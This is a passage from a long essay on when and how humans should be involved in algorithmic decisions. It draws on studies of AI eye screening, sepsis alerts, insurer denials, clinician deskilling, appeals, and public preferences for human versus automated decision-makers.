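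Waiting for a clinician has a drawback here too, because many patients don't come back. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (Rahmati, Smith and colleagues, 2025) includes an American trial of 163 young people with diabetes. All 81 who were offered the AI test at their diabetes clinic completed screening, compared with 18 of the 82 who were referred to an eye specialist in the usual way. The AI test misses 13% of the disease among the people it screens, which is much better than missing all of it among the 78% of referred patients who didn't get screened.

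*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a trial in Rwanda that varied only when patients received their results. An AI had flagged all 275 patients, and researchers told some of them immediately while the others waited for a person to grade their images. Of those told immediately, 51.5% went to their referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited, and they went sooner. Almost half of the first group still didn't go, so if clinicians are involved only after a positive result, some patients may never see one.

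Having people check positive results can also save money. *Artificial intelligence for telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening* cites a study from Singapore in which the estimated yearly cost per patient was $77 with human graders, $66 with AI alone, and $62 when people checked the images the AI had flagged. The checks lowered the cost largely by preventing unnecessary referrals.

The main drawback of moving the clinician out of the process is that, as *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out, it removes any continual signal about how the AI is doing. The specialist's findings would reveal a rise in false alarms, but a rise in missed disease could go unnoticed for a year or more. A clinic could check for missed disease by sending a random sample of negative images to a specialist. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer accepts liability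 by contract, so responsibility is at least clearer than it is for the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones.

### Alerts on the ward

Patients can wait a few weeks for an eye test, but not for treatment of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Seymour and colleagues (2017), in *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis*, studied 49,331 patients at 149 New York hospitals. Each additional hour staff took to complete the first set of treatments was associated with 4% higher odds of dying in hospital.

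Many hospitals use software that monitors patients' records and alerts staff to possible sepsis. The software doesn't prescribe treatment, so a clinician is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, meaning that nothing happens until someone responds. In lending, waiting for a response delays the porter by a few days, but on a ward, inaction can be the most dangerous outcome.

Staff also have reasons not to respond to alerts. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested a model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis, and staff already knew about many of those cases. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis,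 the model identified only 183 who had not received timely antibiotics. A nurse who ignores such alerts might be giving them about the right weight.

Better alerts seem to help when clinicians respond to them. Adams and colleagues (2022) followed 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals whom an early-warning system had flagged before they got antibiotics. Patients whose alerts were confirmed by a clinician within three hours had a risk of dying in hospital that was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment for how ill they were. The study did not randomize response times, and staff may answer fastest on wards that already give better care.

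*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) describes an alert programme at 19 hospitals run by Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system. Alerts went to nurses in a remote centre, who read the patient's record and called the hospital only when they thought it necessary. Patients who reached the alert threshold were 16% less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients at hospitals that had not yet started the programme. The hospitals joined in stages but not in random order, so other improvements may have contributed. The design still makes sense, because early review by a nurse spares bedside clinicians, who have the most contextual information but the least time, from unnecessary interruptions.

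A hospital could also let the software take small steps by itself, such as ordering a blood test. If the alert is wrong, the patient has only had an unnecessary blood test. Starting a powerful drug automatically would be much harder to justify.

### Before an insurer says no

American insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. The law is unusually specific about when clinicians must be involved in these decisions. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars an AI tool from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision, and they must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. Arizona and Maryland passed related laws in 2025.

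Federal rules set a similar requirement for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans. Before a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review the case. In 2024 the agency that runs Medicare said that a plan may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need nursing care, but may not end the care on that prediction alone. The agency later proposed more detailed rules on AI for 2026, but left them out of the version it finalised in April 2025.

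These rules let insurers approve care automatically. Automating only approvals would also suit the porter's lender, but the case for it is stronger here because a wrong refusal can leave a patient without treatment for weeks, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. The reviewer can also learn things that a prediction leaves out, such as why the treating doctor has ruled out the cheaper drug.

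But a rule about who must decide does little to determine how they decide. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system had already marked the claims as mismatches between test and diagnosis, and the doctors signed off on the refusals in batches. Cigna replied that the process didn't delay care because it covered inexpensive services that patients had already received. Even so, the doctors contributed almost nothing to these decisions, although they had the right licence and were involved at the right stage.

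Neither California nor Medicare hides the algorithm's recommendation from the reviewer or sets a minimum review time. The reviewer also works for the organisation that saves money by refusing. WISeR, a Medicare pilot planned to start in six states in January 2026, also allows only clinicians to issue refusals, but it gives the companies that run it a share of the savings.

### When the fallback gets rusty

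All of these arrangements depend on clinicians still being able to do the work when the AI fails or sends them a hard case. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) suggests that they may lose this ability. The researchers studied four clinics in Poland that had started using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors at the clinics used the AI for some patients but not others. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

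Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The fall was six percentage points, though it could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5. The doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the fall. The patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas, though the result held after adjustment for age, sex and the reason for the examination. Venet Osmani, who researches clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies at the clinics had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired. Three months is also very little time for an expert to lose a skill, so the doctors may instead have become less watchful on days without the AI, which would be easier to reverse.

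The explanation makes no difference to a patient whose colonoscopy happens on a day when the system is down. A hospital that relies on its doctors as a fallback should therefore measure how well they work without AI now, because their record from before it was introduced may be out of date. Regular sessions without AI would provide this measurement and some practice, much like the occasional unaided cases that the Dutch data protection authority suggests. But if doctors find more adenomas with AI, the patients in those sessions would get a worse examination. Using simulated cases or old recordings with known results would avoid this problem.

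Clinicians are more likely to lose skills under some arrangements than others. In PRAIM, radiologists still read every scan before the safety net could correct them, so they kept practising. If AI cleared more than half the scans without a radiologist reading them, radiologists would see far fewer normal scans and might get worse at recognising them. Most primary care doctors who use the autonomous eye test never learned to read retinal images, so they have no such skill to lose, and without the test they would have to refer patients to a specialist with a long waiting list.

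### Early or late

| Decision | Can someone undo a mistake? | Can the patient wait? | Does the clinician know more than the AI? | How accurate is the clinician? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing a mammogram | Often only at the next screening, two or three years later | Yes | Not much; both read the same image | Similar to good AI; the two together find more cancers |
| Clearing a retinal photograph | Usually at the next test, a year later | Yes, but many never return | Not much | High for eye specialists, low for most other doctors |
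| Responding to a sepsis alert | Sometimes not at all | No | Yes, at the bedside | Often ahead of the alert |
| Refusing to pay for care | Yes, but treatment may come too late | It depends on the illness | Yes, if they read the file or call the doctor | It depends on their specialty and time |

The case for involving a clinician before a decision is clearest when an insurer might refuse care. The insurer can approve the easy requests at once, a clinician reviewing the rest can find out something new, and an unjustified refusal may do harm that a later payment can't repair. Sepsis looks similar in the table except that there is less time, so the machine should start the process. A clinician still has to decide on treatment, and the hospital needs a second person who will respond if the clinician doesn't.

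For mammograms and retinal photographs, the clinician has little extra information, so the choice depends more on accuracy and on who is available. A Swedish woman would otherwise have two experts read her mammogram, so replacing both with AI could leave her worse off. A teenager with diabetes who would not otherwise reach an eye clinic gives up much less. Software with the same error rate could therefore be a reasonable substitute for a clinician in a town without an eye specialist, but a poor one near an eye hospital.

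## Is the right to a human reviewer afterwards enough?

When software refuses a loan or rejects a claim with no officer or clinician involved, the person affected may still be able to ask a human to review the decision. How much that helps depends on whether the reviewer checks that the software used the right data and applied its rule properly, or makes a new decision from the facts.

The porter would probably lose if the reviewer only checked the original decision for errors. Her file correctly shows six months without pay, and if the model works as its developers intended, 22% is the right score for that file. The lender's limit is 15%, so the refusal would stand. A reviewer making a fresh decision could ask why her pay stopped, hear about her father, and approve the loan.

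### What the reviewer needs

In 2019 the Australian government asked for comments on eight proposed principles for ethical AI. One was contestability, meaning that people can challenge what an algorithm decides about them. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed the 65 published responses that discussed it or related ideas such as appeals. Most respondents assumed that the complaints procedures, ombudsmen and courts that review human decisions would review algorithmic ones too. Some insisted on a human reviewer, but very few considered how that person would do the job.

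Lyons and colleagues say organisations would still have to decide whether the reviewer looks only at the input data or also at the algorithm, which rules apply if the reviewer makes a completely new decision, and whether the reviewer may rely on information the algorithm has already used. Most of the responses came from companies and academics, so the people most likely to need an appeal had little say.

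A reviewer who is checking the model needs the data as it stood on the day of the decision, the score, the limit, and a way to rerun the model. A reviewer who is making a fresh decision also needs the original data, along with anything the applicant can add. The reviewer also needs permission to depart from the 15% limit.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, work out which kinds of evidence should lead an organisation, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. The simplest kind is evidence that the data was wrong. If the porter's file also listed a debt belonging to someone else with the same name, and removing it brought her score below 15%, the lender should approve her.

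Disagreement between equally good models also counts. Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different answers about particular people. Suppose the lender trains 20 such models, and 13 would refuse the porter while 7 would approve her. Whichever answer her file supports, at least 7 of the 20 are wrong about her, so a lender that picks one with no reason to prefer it has at least a 35% chance of picking a wrong one.

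The remaining category, "overruling evidence", covers facts outside the file that would change the decision. A student accused of cheating might produce handwritten notes and early drafts, and the porter can explain her leave. A reviewer can find wrong data and conflicting models by checking, but will miss overruling evidence unless they are willing to decide the case afresh.

An explanation of the refusal is weaker evidence of a mistake in the porter's own case than it seems. If it showed that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, something would be wrong with the model. But Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such an oddity shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near her case, perhaps for applicants slightly different from her. They also propose letting people test the model with altered inputs. If the porter removed the gap and her score fell to 9%, she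 would know that she had to explain the gap.

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes a similar right, based on 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions. Challengers who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases, and those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart says this gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach that point. One person also classified all the cases. These figures therefore don't show that the porter would win if she could test the model.

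Appeals are harder to prepare when an official considered the score but did not simply follow it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that an official can misuse a good prediction, so the person appealing also needs to know how the official interpreted it.

A reviewer needs to see the machine's score to check it, but may anchor on it when deciding the case afresh. Hiding the score helps less on appeal than at the first decision, because only refused applicants appeal and the reviewer therefore knows the result. A lender could mix some approved applications into the queue so that the reviewer can't assume every file was refused. The reviewer would record a decision on each file, then open the score and investigate any disagreement.

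The reviewer's independence also matters. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends an appeals unit separate from the people who made the decision, with an outside body such as an ombudsman above it. Adobe objected in its Australian submission that internal reviews could burden small businesses. Even a well-staffed appeals unit needs published criteria and the power to correct errors. Stewart describes a failure in which a credit bureau admits an error but leaves the record unchanged.

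### When appeals add errors

Huq thinks individual appeals can make a system less accurate overall. He expects wealth, knowledge and social class to be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of the case. The reviewer then hears both true and false stories and can't easily tell them apart. He considers allowing appeals only from people who narrowly missed the threshold, but a reviewer would still reverse some correct refusals.

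Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* is a shorter version of Huq's argument that applies it to the International Baccalaureate. In 2020 the organisation cancelled its final exams and estimated grades partly from data on schools and earlier exams. If mostly wealthy parents appealed, and some of their children had deserved their low grades, wrongly raising those grades could increase the total number of errors. Appeals would also leave inflated grades in place.

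An invented example shows how this could happen. An insurer refuses 1,000 requests for treatment, 100 of them wrongly.

| | Wrongly refused | Rightly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 100 | 900 |
| People who appeal | 50 | 300 |
| Appeals that succeed | 40 | 60 |
| Errors after the appeals | 60 still refused | 60 wrongly approved |

Errors rise from 100 to 120 because the machine was already right about 300 of the 350 people who appealed (86%). They rise even though people with good cases are more likely to appeal (50% against 33%) and the reviewer gets 80% of both groups right. If all 100 wrongly refused people had appealed to the same reviewer, errors would have fallen to 80. An insurer could therefore improve its results by helping people with good cases appeal, as well as by training its reviewers.

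Counting errors gives them all equal weight. These appeals removed 40 wrongful refusals and added 60 wrongful approvals, which is an improvement if a wrongful refusal is more than one and a half times as bad as a wrongful approval. It surely is when a refusal would deny a patient cancer treatment they need and an approval would make the insurer pay for an unnecessary scan.

In lending, the comparison is less favourable to appeals. About 78 in 100 applicants with the porter's score would repay, so most refusals at that score turn away someone who would have repaid. The lender accepts this because it treats a default as nearly six times as costly as refusing someone who would have repaid. That figure leaves out the harm to the porter of being refused, which a legislator might reasonably include.

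Freiesleben and colleagues partly answer Huq by proving that someone who makes the best possible prediction from the available evidence won't, on average, make more errors after getting more evidence. This holds for a simple count of errors when the threshold is 50%. With the lender's 15% limit, the count can rise while the total cost of the errors falls. If appeals raise the total cost too, the cause is how reviewers weigh the evidence, and Huq's argument relies on findings that real reviewers weigh it badly. Reviewers also see only the evidence that the applicant chooses to send.

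Appeals can reveal faults that affect other people. Suppose the 40 patients in the example who won their appeals all had the same test result, which the system misread. Correcting the system could help the 50 wrongly refused patients who never appealed. Huq accepts that individual reviews, alongside audits, may help to diagnose such problems. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes that organisations publish a register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting changes to the rules.

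But an organisation can lose appeals for years without changing anything. An Australian government system, now known as Robodebt, compared welfare payments with tax returns and sent demands for repayment. The letters pressed people to prove that they owed nothing, although the law required the government to prove the debt. Lyons and colleagues write that a tribunal overturned some debts for reasons that applied to the whole system, but the government kept using it. The government conceded that the system was unlawful and agreed to refunds only after a class action. Many people had never contested their debts. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group that Lyons and colleagues cite, governments have used the existence of appeals as a reason to resist reform.

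### What reversal rates show

American health insurers publish some of the best figures on appeals. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests to approve care in advance, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of these refusals, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly. The data don't separate refusals that involved an algorithm from others.

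Appealed refusals are not a random sample, so their reversal rate doesn't show that four in five of all refusals were wrong. Doctors are more likely to spend time on an appeal they expect to win. KFF, a health policy research organisation, adds that some original requests may have lacked the required documents. In those cases, the refusal could have been correct on the evidence the insurer had, and reversed only because the appeal supplied more.

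*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Based on expert reviews of the files, it estimated that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. By contrast, KFF reports that more than 80% of appeals succeeded that year.

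Still, appeals seem to have corrected fewer than half of the mistakes. The inspector general's estimate implies that about 130 of every 1,000 requests refused in 2019 met the rules. People appealed against 75 of those 1,000 refusals and won a little over 60. Even if every win corrected a mistake, about 70 requests were still wrongly refused. Advisory Board (2022) reports that insurers in the inspector general's study reversed only about 3% of refusals, which would leave about 100. These are rough estimates, since the sample was small and the sources cover different groups of insurers.

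Reversal rates also vary with the service and the insurer. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs, people appealed against 19.6% of refusals for certain ambulance journeys in 2022 and won 26.3% of those appeals. For some kinds of medical equipment, they appealed against only 1.5% of refusals and won 63.9% of the appeals, perhaps because only the strongest cases were appealed. But a low appeal rate doesn't always come with a high success rate. In 2024, people appealed against only 1.6% of refusals by Kaiser's Medicare Advantage plans and won 51% of those appeals, the lowest success rate among the large insurers. A regulator therefore can't infer the number of mistakes from the reversal rate.

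Later figures need similar care. For 2025, MedCity News (2026) reports success rates of about 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. These figures come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), which relies on insurers' published reports, which don't have to follow a standard format. The fall from 80.7% may be partly due to the different data.

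The same confusion could affect claims about AI. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) describes a lawsuit alleging that a Medicare Advantage insurer used a model with a known error rate of 90% to override doctors. If that figure is the share of appeals that succeeded, it is weak evidence of how often the model was wrong about patients who never appealed. An insurer could estimate that rate by having clinicians review a random sample of unchallenged refusals, as the inspector general did.

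### Too late, or not at all

Winning an appeal doesn't undo harm caused by the wait. KFF notes that patients who won may have had to wait for care, and that such delays can harm their health. The porter could wait up to three months under the British deadlines for complex requests. If she loses her job in the meantime because she can't get to night shifts, getting the loan later won't restore it.

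An organisation can sometimes prevent this by leaving things as they are until the review ends. A benefits agency could keep paying, or hold off collecting an alleged debt. Michigan's agency would have done far less damage if it had waited before taking people's wages and tax refunds. But the porter doesn't have a loan yet, so only a quick review, or one before the refusal, would help her.

People must also know that there is something to appeal. American state governments have failed to tell people about algorithmic decisions, explain them adequately, or say how to appeal, according to AI Now reports that Lyons and colleagues summarise. Lyons and colleagues also cite a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's decision. Many had received no instructions on how to appeal, and some never got a reply. The job candidates whom the hiring tool marked red are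 even worse off, because their rejections appear to come from a manager and so they have no reason to ask for a human reviewer.

### Opting out beforehand

A person who opts out of automation gets a human decision from the start, so a machine's mistake can't harm them while they wait for a review. Huq reads Article 22 of the GDPR as a broad opt-out of this kind, although regulators treat it as a ban.

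Opting out depends even more on notice than appealing does, because the porter would have to learn about the machine before she applied. If the officer takes two weeks and the machine takes seconds, someone who needs a car by Monday hardly has a choice. A lender might also treat a request for an officer as a sign that the applicant has something to explain. If well-informed people are the most likely to opt out, Huq's worry about who appeals applies here too.

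*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) concerns a different problem, but it helps to explain why a box on a form may not be enough. Ji borrows the word "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for large and often irreversible choices about how to live. Ji contrasts opting with drifting into a future through inertia or procedure, and argues that AI can make a choice look deliberate while weakening the person's ability to make it. Someone who accepts a recommendation or fails to appeal seems to have chosen. Ji thinks disadvantaged people are the least able to bear the consequences when such a choice goes wrong.

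The paper is a philosophical argument and doesn't study how people use opt-outs. Still, a porter who clicks past a notice about automated processing at the end of a long shift has drifted in this sense, and the lender should not treat her click as a considered preference for an automated decision.

A lender could instead offer the choice when the machine is about to refuse her. The lender would tell her that the six-month gap in her income is the problem and give her a week to explain it to an officer before the refusal takes effect. She would then know, before the refusal did her any harm, that she needed a person.

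## How much human involvement do the people affected want?

A lender that gave the porter a week to talk to an officer would be assuming that she wanted to. Many experiments test whether people would rather have a person or a machine decide, but fewer measure how much they want the person to do.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, had 1,598 Americans rate the fairness of three kinds of public decision: where to send police, which pupils a school should admit, and where to settle refugees so that they find work. Each participant read about one way of dividing the work between officials and a computer program, applied to all three decisions. These ranged from officials analysing and deciding every case without a computer to a program making decisions that nobody could override. In between, officials had a program's prediction and either always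 did their own analysis too, or usually relied on the program and analysed only some cases.

| Average fairness, from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair) | All | Policing | Schools | Refugees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials alone | 4.89 | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 |
| Program, and officials always do their own analysis | 5.20 | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| Program, and officials sometimes do their own analysis | 4.84 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 |
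| Program alone | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 |

Participants rated the arrangement with a full human analysis fairest in every setting, though in schools its lead over officials deciding without a program could be due to chance. Overall, they thought occasional human analysis was about as fair as having no program. They were evidently less strict than the ICO, which doesn't count spot checks as human involvement.

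Participants also expected the program with a full human analysis to be the most accurate, which explains much of its lead in the fairness ratings. But they considered the program alone less fair than officials alone even though they thought the two were about equally accurate, so fear of mistakes doesn't explain their dislike of full automation. In policing, however, they rated officers deciding alone as no fairer than the program alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that this reflects distrust of the police after events such as the murder of George Floyd.

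*Humans versus machines* (Kern, Gerdon and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in a more representative study, which surveyed a random sample of about 3,900 people in Germany. On average, respondents considered decisions made by a person with an algorithm's recommendation about as fair as decisions made mainly by a person alone. They considered full automation less fair, especially for employment and early release from prison, and objected to it less in banking. In a survey in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), respondents trusted human workers and human-AI teams almost equally (3.41 and 3.43), and AI alone less (3.02).

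### What job seekers choose

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers which of two hiring systems they would rather be judged by. Each person chose eight times in a conjoint experiment, where the researchers varied several features of the systems at random to estimate how much each one affected the choice.

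| Change to the hiring system | Increase in its chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| A person decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 28.7 points |
| AI screens applicants and a person decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 points |
| A person reviews rejections on appeal | 15.6 points |
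| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 points |

Involving a person therefore affected choices about as much as preventing two thirds of the wrongful rejections. But job seekers hardly distinguished between having a person decide about everyone and having AI screen first, which lets it reject an applicant before any person sees the application. AI screening was only 3 points less popular, and the difference didn't grow when the AI made more mistakes. Job seekers may have wanted a person somewhere in the process without considering whether that person would see their own application.

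Having a person in the original decision didn't make an appeal less attractive. Appeals added 2.5 points more when a person was involved in that decision, but this difference was not significant in a second standard statistical model, so it is weak evidence that human involvement and appeals reinforce each other. The value of opting out was the same whether or not a person was involved.

People valued an appeal about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. The difference was only 0.1 points. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat any difference below 5 points as negligible, and the data ruled out a larger one. If people wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more at the higher error rate, because three times as many qualified applicants would need one. The results for opting out and bias audits were similar. Wang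 and colleagues conclude that a simple error-correction account is wrong and that applicants may value procedure partly for its own sake, which would fit the arguments from dignity.

They acknowledge other explanations. Applicants may doubt that appeals work at a firm that makes so many mistakes, or take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the true error rate is lower than the stated one. Participants didn't learn how often appeals succeeded. Varying that success rate would test more directly whether people want an appeal they are unlikely to win.

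*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, cites two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which adding a manager's review after an AI rejection improved applicants' reactions to the employer.

### When control makes decisions worse

People who use an algorithm also like to keep some control over it, even if they use that control badly. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, many of them students in Zurich, to predict how well American pupils had done in a maths test, and paid them more for accurate predictions. Participants could get estimates from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the estimates unchanged, while the other could adjust them.

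The first group chose the model 66% of the time, and the group that could adjust estimates chose it 7 percentage points more often. But the adjustments raised the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Participants were slightly less likely to change the worst quarter of the estimates than the rest (60% against 64%), and made smaller changes when they did. They had the same nine facts about each pupil as the model, so they had little chance of recognising its worst mistakes.

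The loss of accuracy was small, and someone who could phone the pupil's teacher might have done better. These participants were also using the model, whereas the model would be making a prediction about the porter. A loan officer might accept a scoring system more readily if allowed to adjust the scores, but that helps the porter only if the adjustments are good.

Most participants still thought that a person should almost always monitor algorithms that make important decisions. They got no feedback during the task, so their answers don't show whether they would accept less accuracy in return for human oversight or didn't expect oversight to reduce accuracy.

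### What performance figures change

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, asked about 9,000 Americans to choose between decision-makers for either bail or bank loans. Participants saw figures on each one's accuracy and fairness: its rate of crime or default, and the shares of low-risk white and minority people whom it wrongly jailed or refused a loan. Between an algorithm and a human whose figures were equally good on average, participants chose the human 7.6 percentage points more often for bail and 4.3 points more often for loans.

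Better performance could outweigh the preference for human decision-makers. In the bail scenario, most people would choose an algorithm over an otherwise identical judge if its decisions led to a crime rate at least 8 percentage points lower. For loans, each additional percentage point of defaults reduced a decision-maker's chance of being chosen by 4.3 percentage points, about as much as being an algorithm did.

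Differences between racial groups had much less effect. For bail, closing a 20-point gap between the groups' rates of wrongful detention mattered to people about as much as reducing both rates by 3 points. Yet when asked directly, more people named equal rates as their top priority (26%) than low rates (20%). Respondents had to calculate the gap themselves, so some may have overlooked it, but those who spent longer on the survey gave it no more weight. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that support for algorithms designed to affect groups equally fell sharply as they became less accurate than the alternative.

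Bansak and Paulson's participants seemed to have a much weaker preference for a human than Wang and colleagues' job seekers did, but they were judging decisions about other people and had no option that combined a person with an algorithm.

### Hypothetical choices, defaults and stakes

The range of figures people see may also affect the result. Bansak and Paulson used default rates from 0% to 10% and crime rates from 10% to 50%. Each additional percentage point reduced support for a decision-maker by 4.3 points for defaults and 1.1 points for crime. Over the full ranges, the effects are almost identical, at about 43 and 44 points. The two decisions differ in other ways, but people may have judged each figure against the others they had seen. If so, Wang and colleagues' results don't mean that job seekers would always accept a wrongful rejection rate 20 points higher to have a person decide.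 They might have chosen very differently if the error rates had ranged from 1% to 3%.

Wang and colleagues also presented human review as having no drawbacks, though it can mean a long wait. People may put up with systems they dislike. The job seekers were more willing to apply to employers that use AI in hiring (3.24 out of 5) than to agree that such employers have the right to do so (2.85). So a lender can't treat steady applications as approval of its methods. Most of this research also comes from a few countries. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 studies and found that almost all the data came from Western democracies.

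Evidence from real choices is rarer. Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* reports an experiment in which either recruiters or AI voice agents interviewed 70,000 job applicants. Of the applicants who could choose, 78% picked the AI, according to Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*. Convenience may have been a reason, since eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that applicants could book AI interviews sooner. The result doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, because human recruiters still made every hiring decision, and people may be happy to talk to a machine as long as a person decides.

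People's choices also depend on which option an organisation gives them first. In Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, the legal scholars Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch describe a survey of about 4,000 people. They randomly assigned each person a human or an algorithm to make a decision, gave some details of cost, speed and accuracy, and offered a switch. Of those who started with the algorithm, 62% kept it, while 42% of those who started with a human switched to the algorithm. The starting point therefore changed the algorithm's share by 20 percentage points.

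Defaults had less effect when people had a good reason to switch. When the default was an error-prone human and the alternative was an accurate algorithm, 72% switched. With no information about accuracy, 65% chose the human.

Bambauer and Risch also conclude that more people want a human to decide as the stakes rise. 56.4% chose the algorithm for a coffee-shop gift card, while 56% chose the human for a traffic fine of several hundred dollars. But 58.4% chose the algorithm for a bank loan, where the stakes are much higher than for a gift card. People may have been reacting to the threat of punishment as well as to the amount at stake.

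### Should preference settle the matter?

Bambauer and Risch argue that democracies normally treat people as the best judges of their own interests, at least when a choice affects nobody else. If the porter would accept a slower and somewhat less accurate decision for the chance to explain herself, an average error rate is a poor reason to refuse her. An officer might also be more likely than the model to get her case right, because she can tell the officer something the model doesn't take into account.

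Ignoring people's preferences can also defeat the purpose of an accurate system, because reducing errors in the claims an agency receives doesn't help people who are too afraid to apply. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, warn that people may not claim benefits if they fear that an AI will wrongly accuse them of fraud. In their British study, people who were more averse to a particular AI system also expected to lose more trust in a government that used it.

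However, many mistakes harm people who had no part in the choice. A defendant may prefer a lenient judge, but a wrongful release can harm a stranger. The public's preference may also rest on a mistaken view of accuracy. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants rated officials and programs as about equally accurate, although statistical models usually predict better. In Bansak and Paulson's bail scenario, people who believed that human judges were both fairer and better at preventing crime chose the human 63% of the time, while those who believed this of algorithms chose the algorithm 56% of the time. Better information might change both groups' minds, and it seems wrong to make decisions less accurate to satisfy a preference that people would drop if they knew the facts.

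The people affected by a decision may also want something different from what the general public wants. In Dong and colleagues' representative American sample, people would accept a 2.4-percentage-point increase in wrongful refusals of benefits for each week that AI saved. But welfare claimants were about 6 points less willing than others, on a 100-point scale, to let AI decide. People who didn't claim benefits overestimated claimants' willingness, and British participants did so even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A government that followed the average preference would mostly be acting on the views of people who don't depend on the decision.

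Claimants may also want more than a formal right to complain. Telling some British participants that a wrongly refused claimant could seek redress had no significant effect on their willingness to let AI decide. The job seekers showed a strong interest in appeals, but they were comparing two systems side by side, with the appeal listed as one of six features. They could also apply to another employer, an alternative that people who need welfare benefits don't have.

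A private lender could leave much of the choice between an algorithm and a loan officer to the applicant. It could state the error rates and waiting times for both, preselect neither, and mention that an officer can consider facts missing from the file. The lender would still have to check whether the loans officers approved were repaid, because if too many borrowers defaulted, others might pay higher interest rates.
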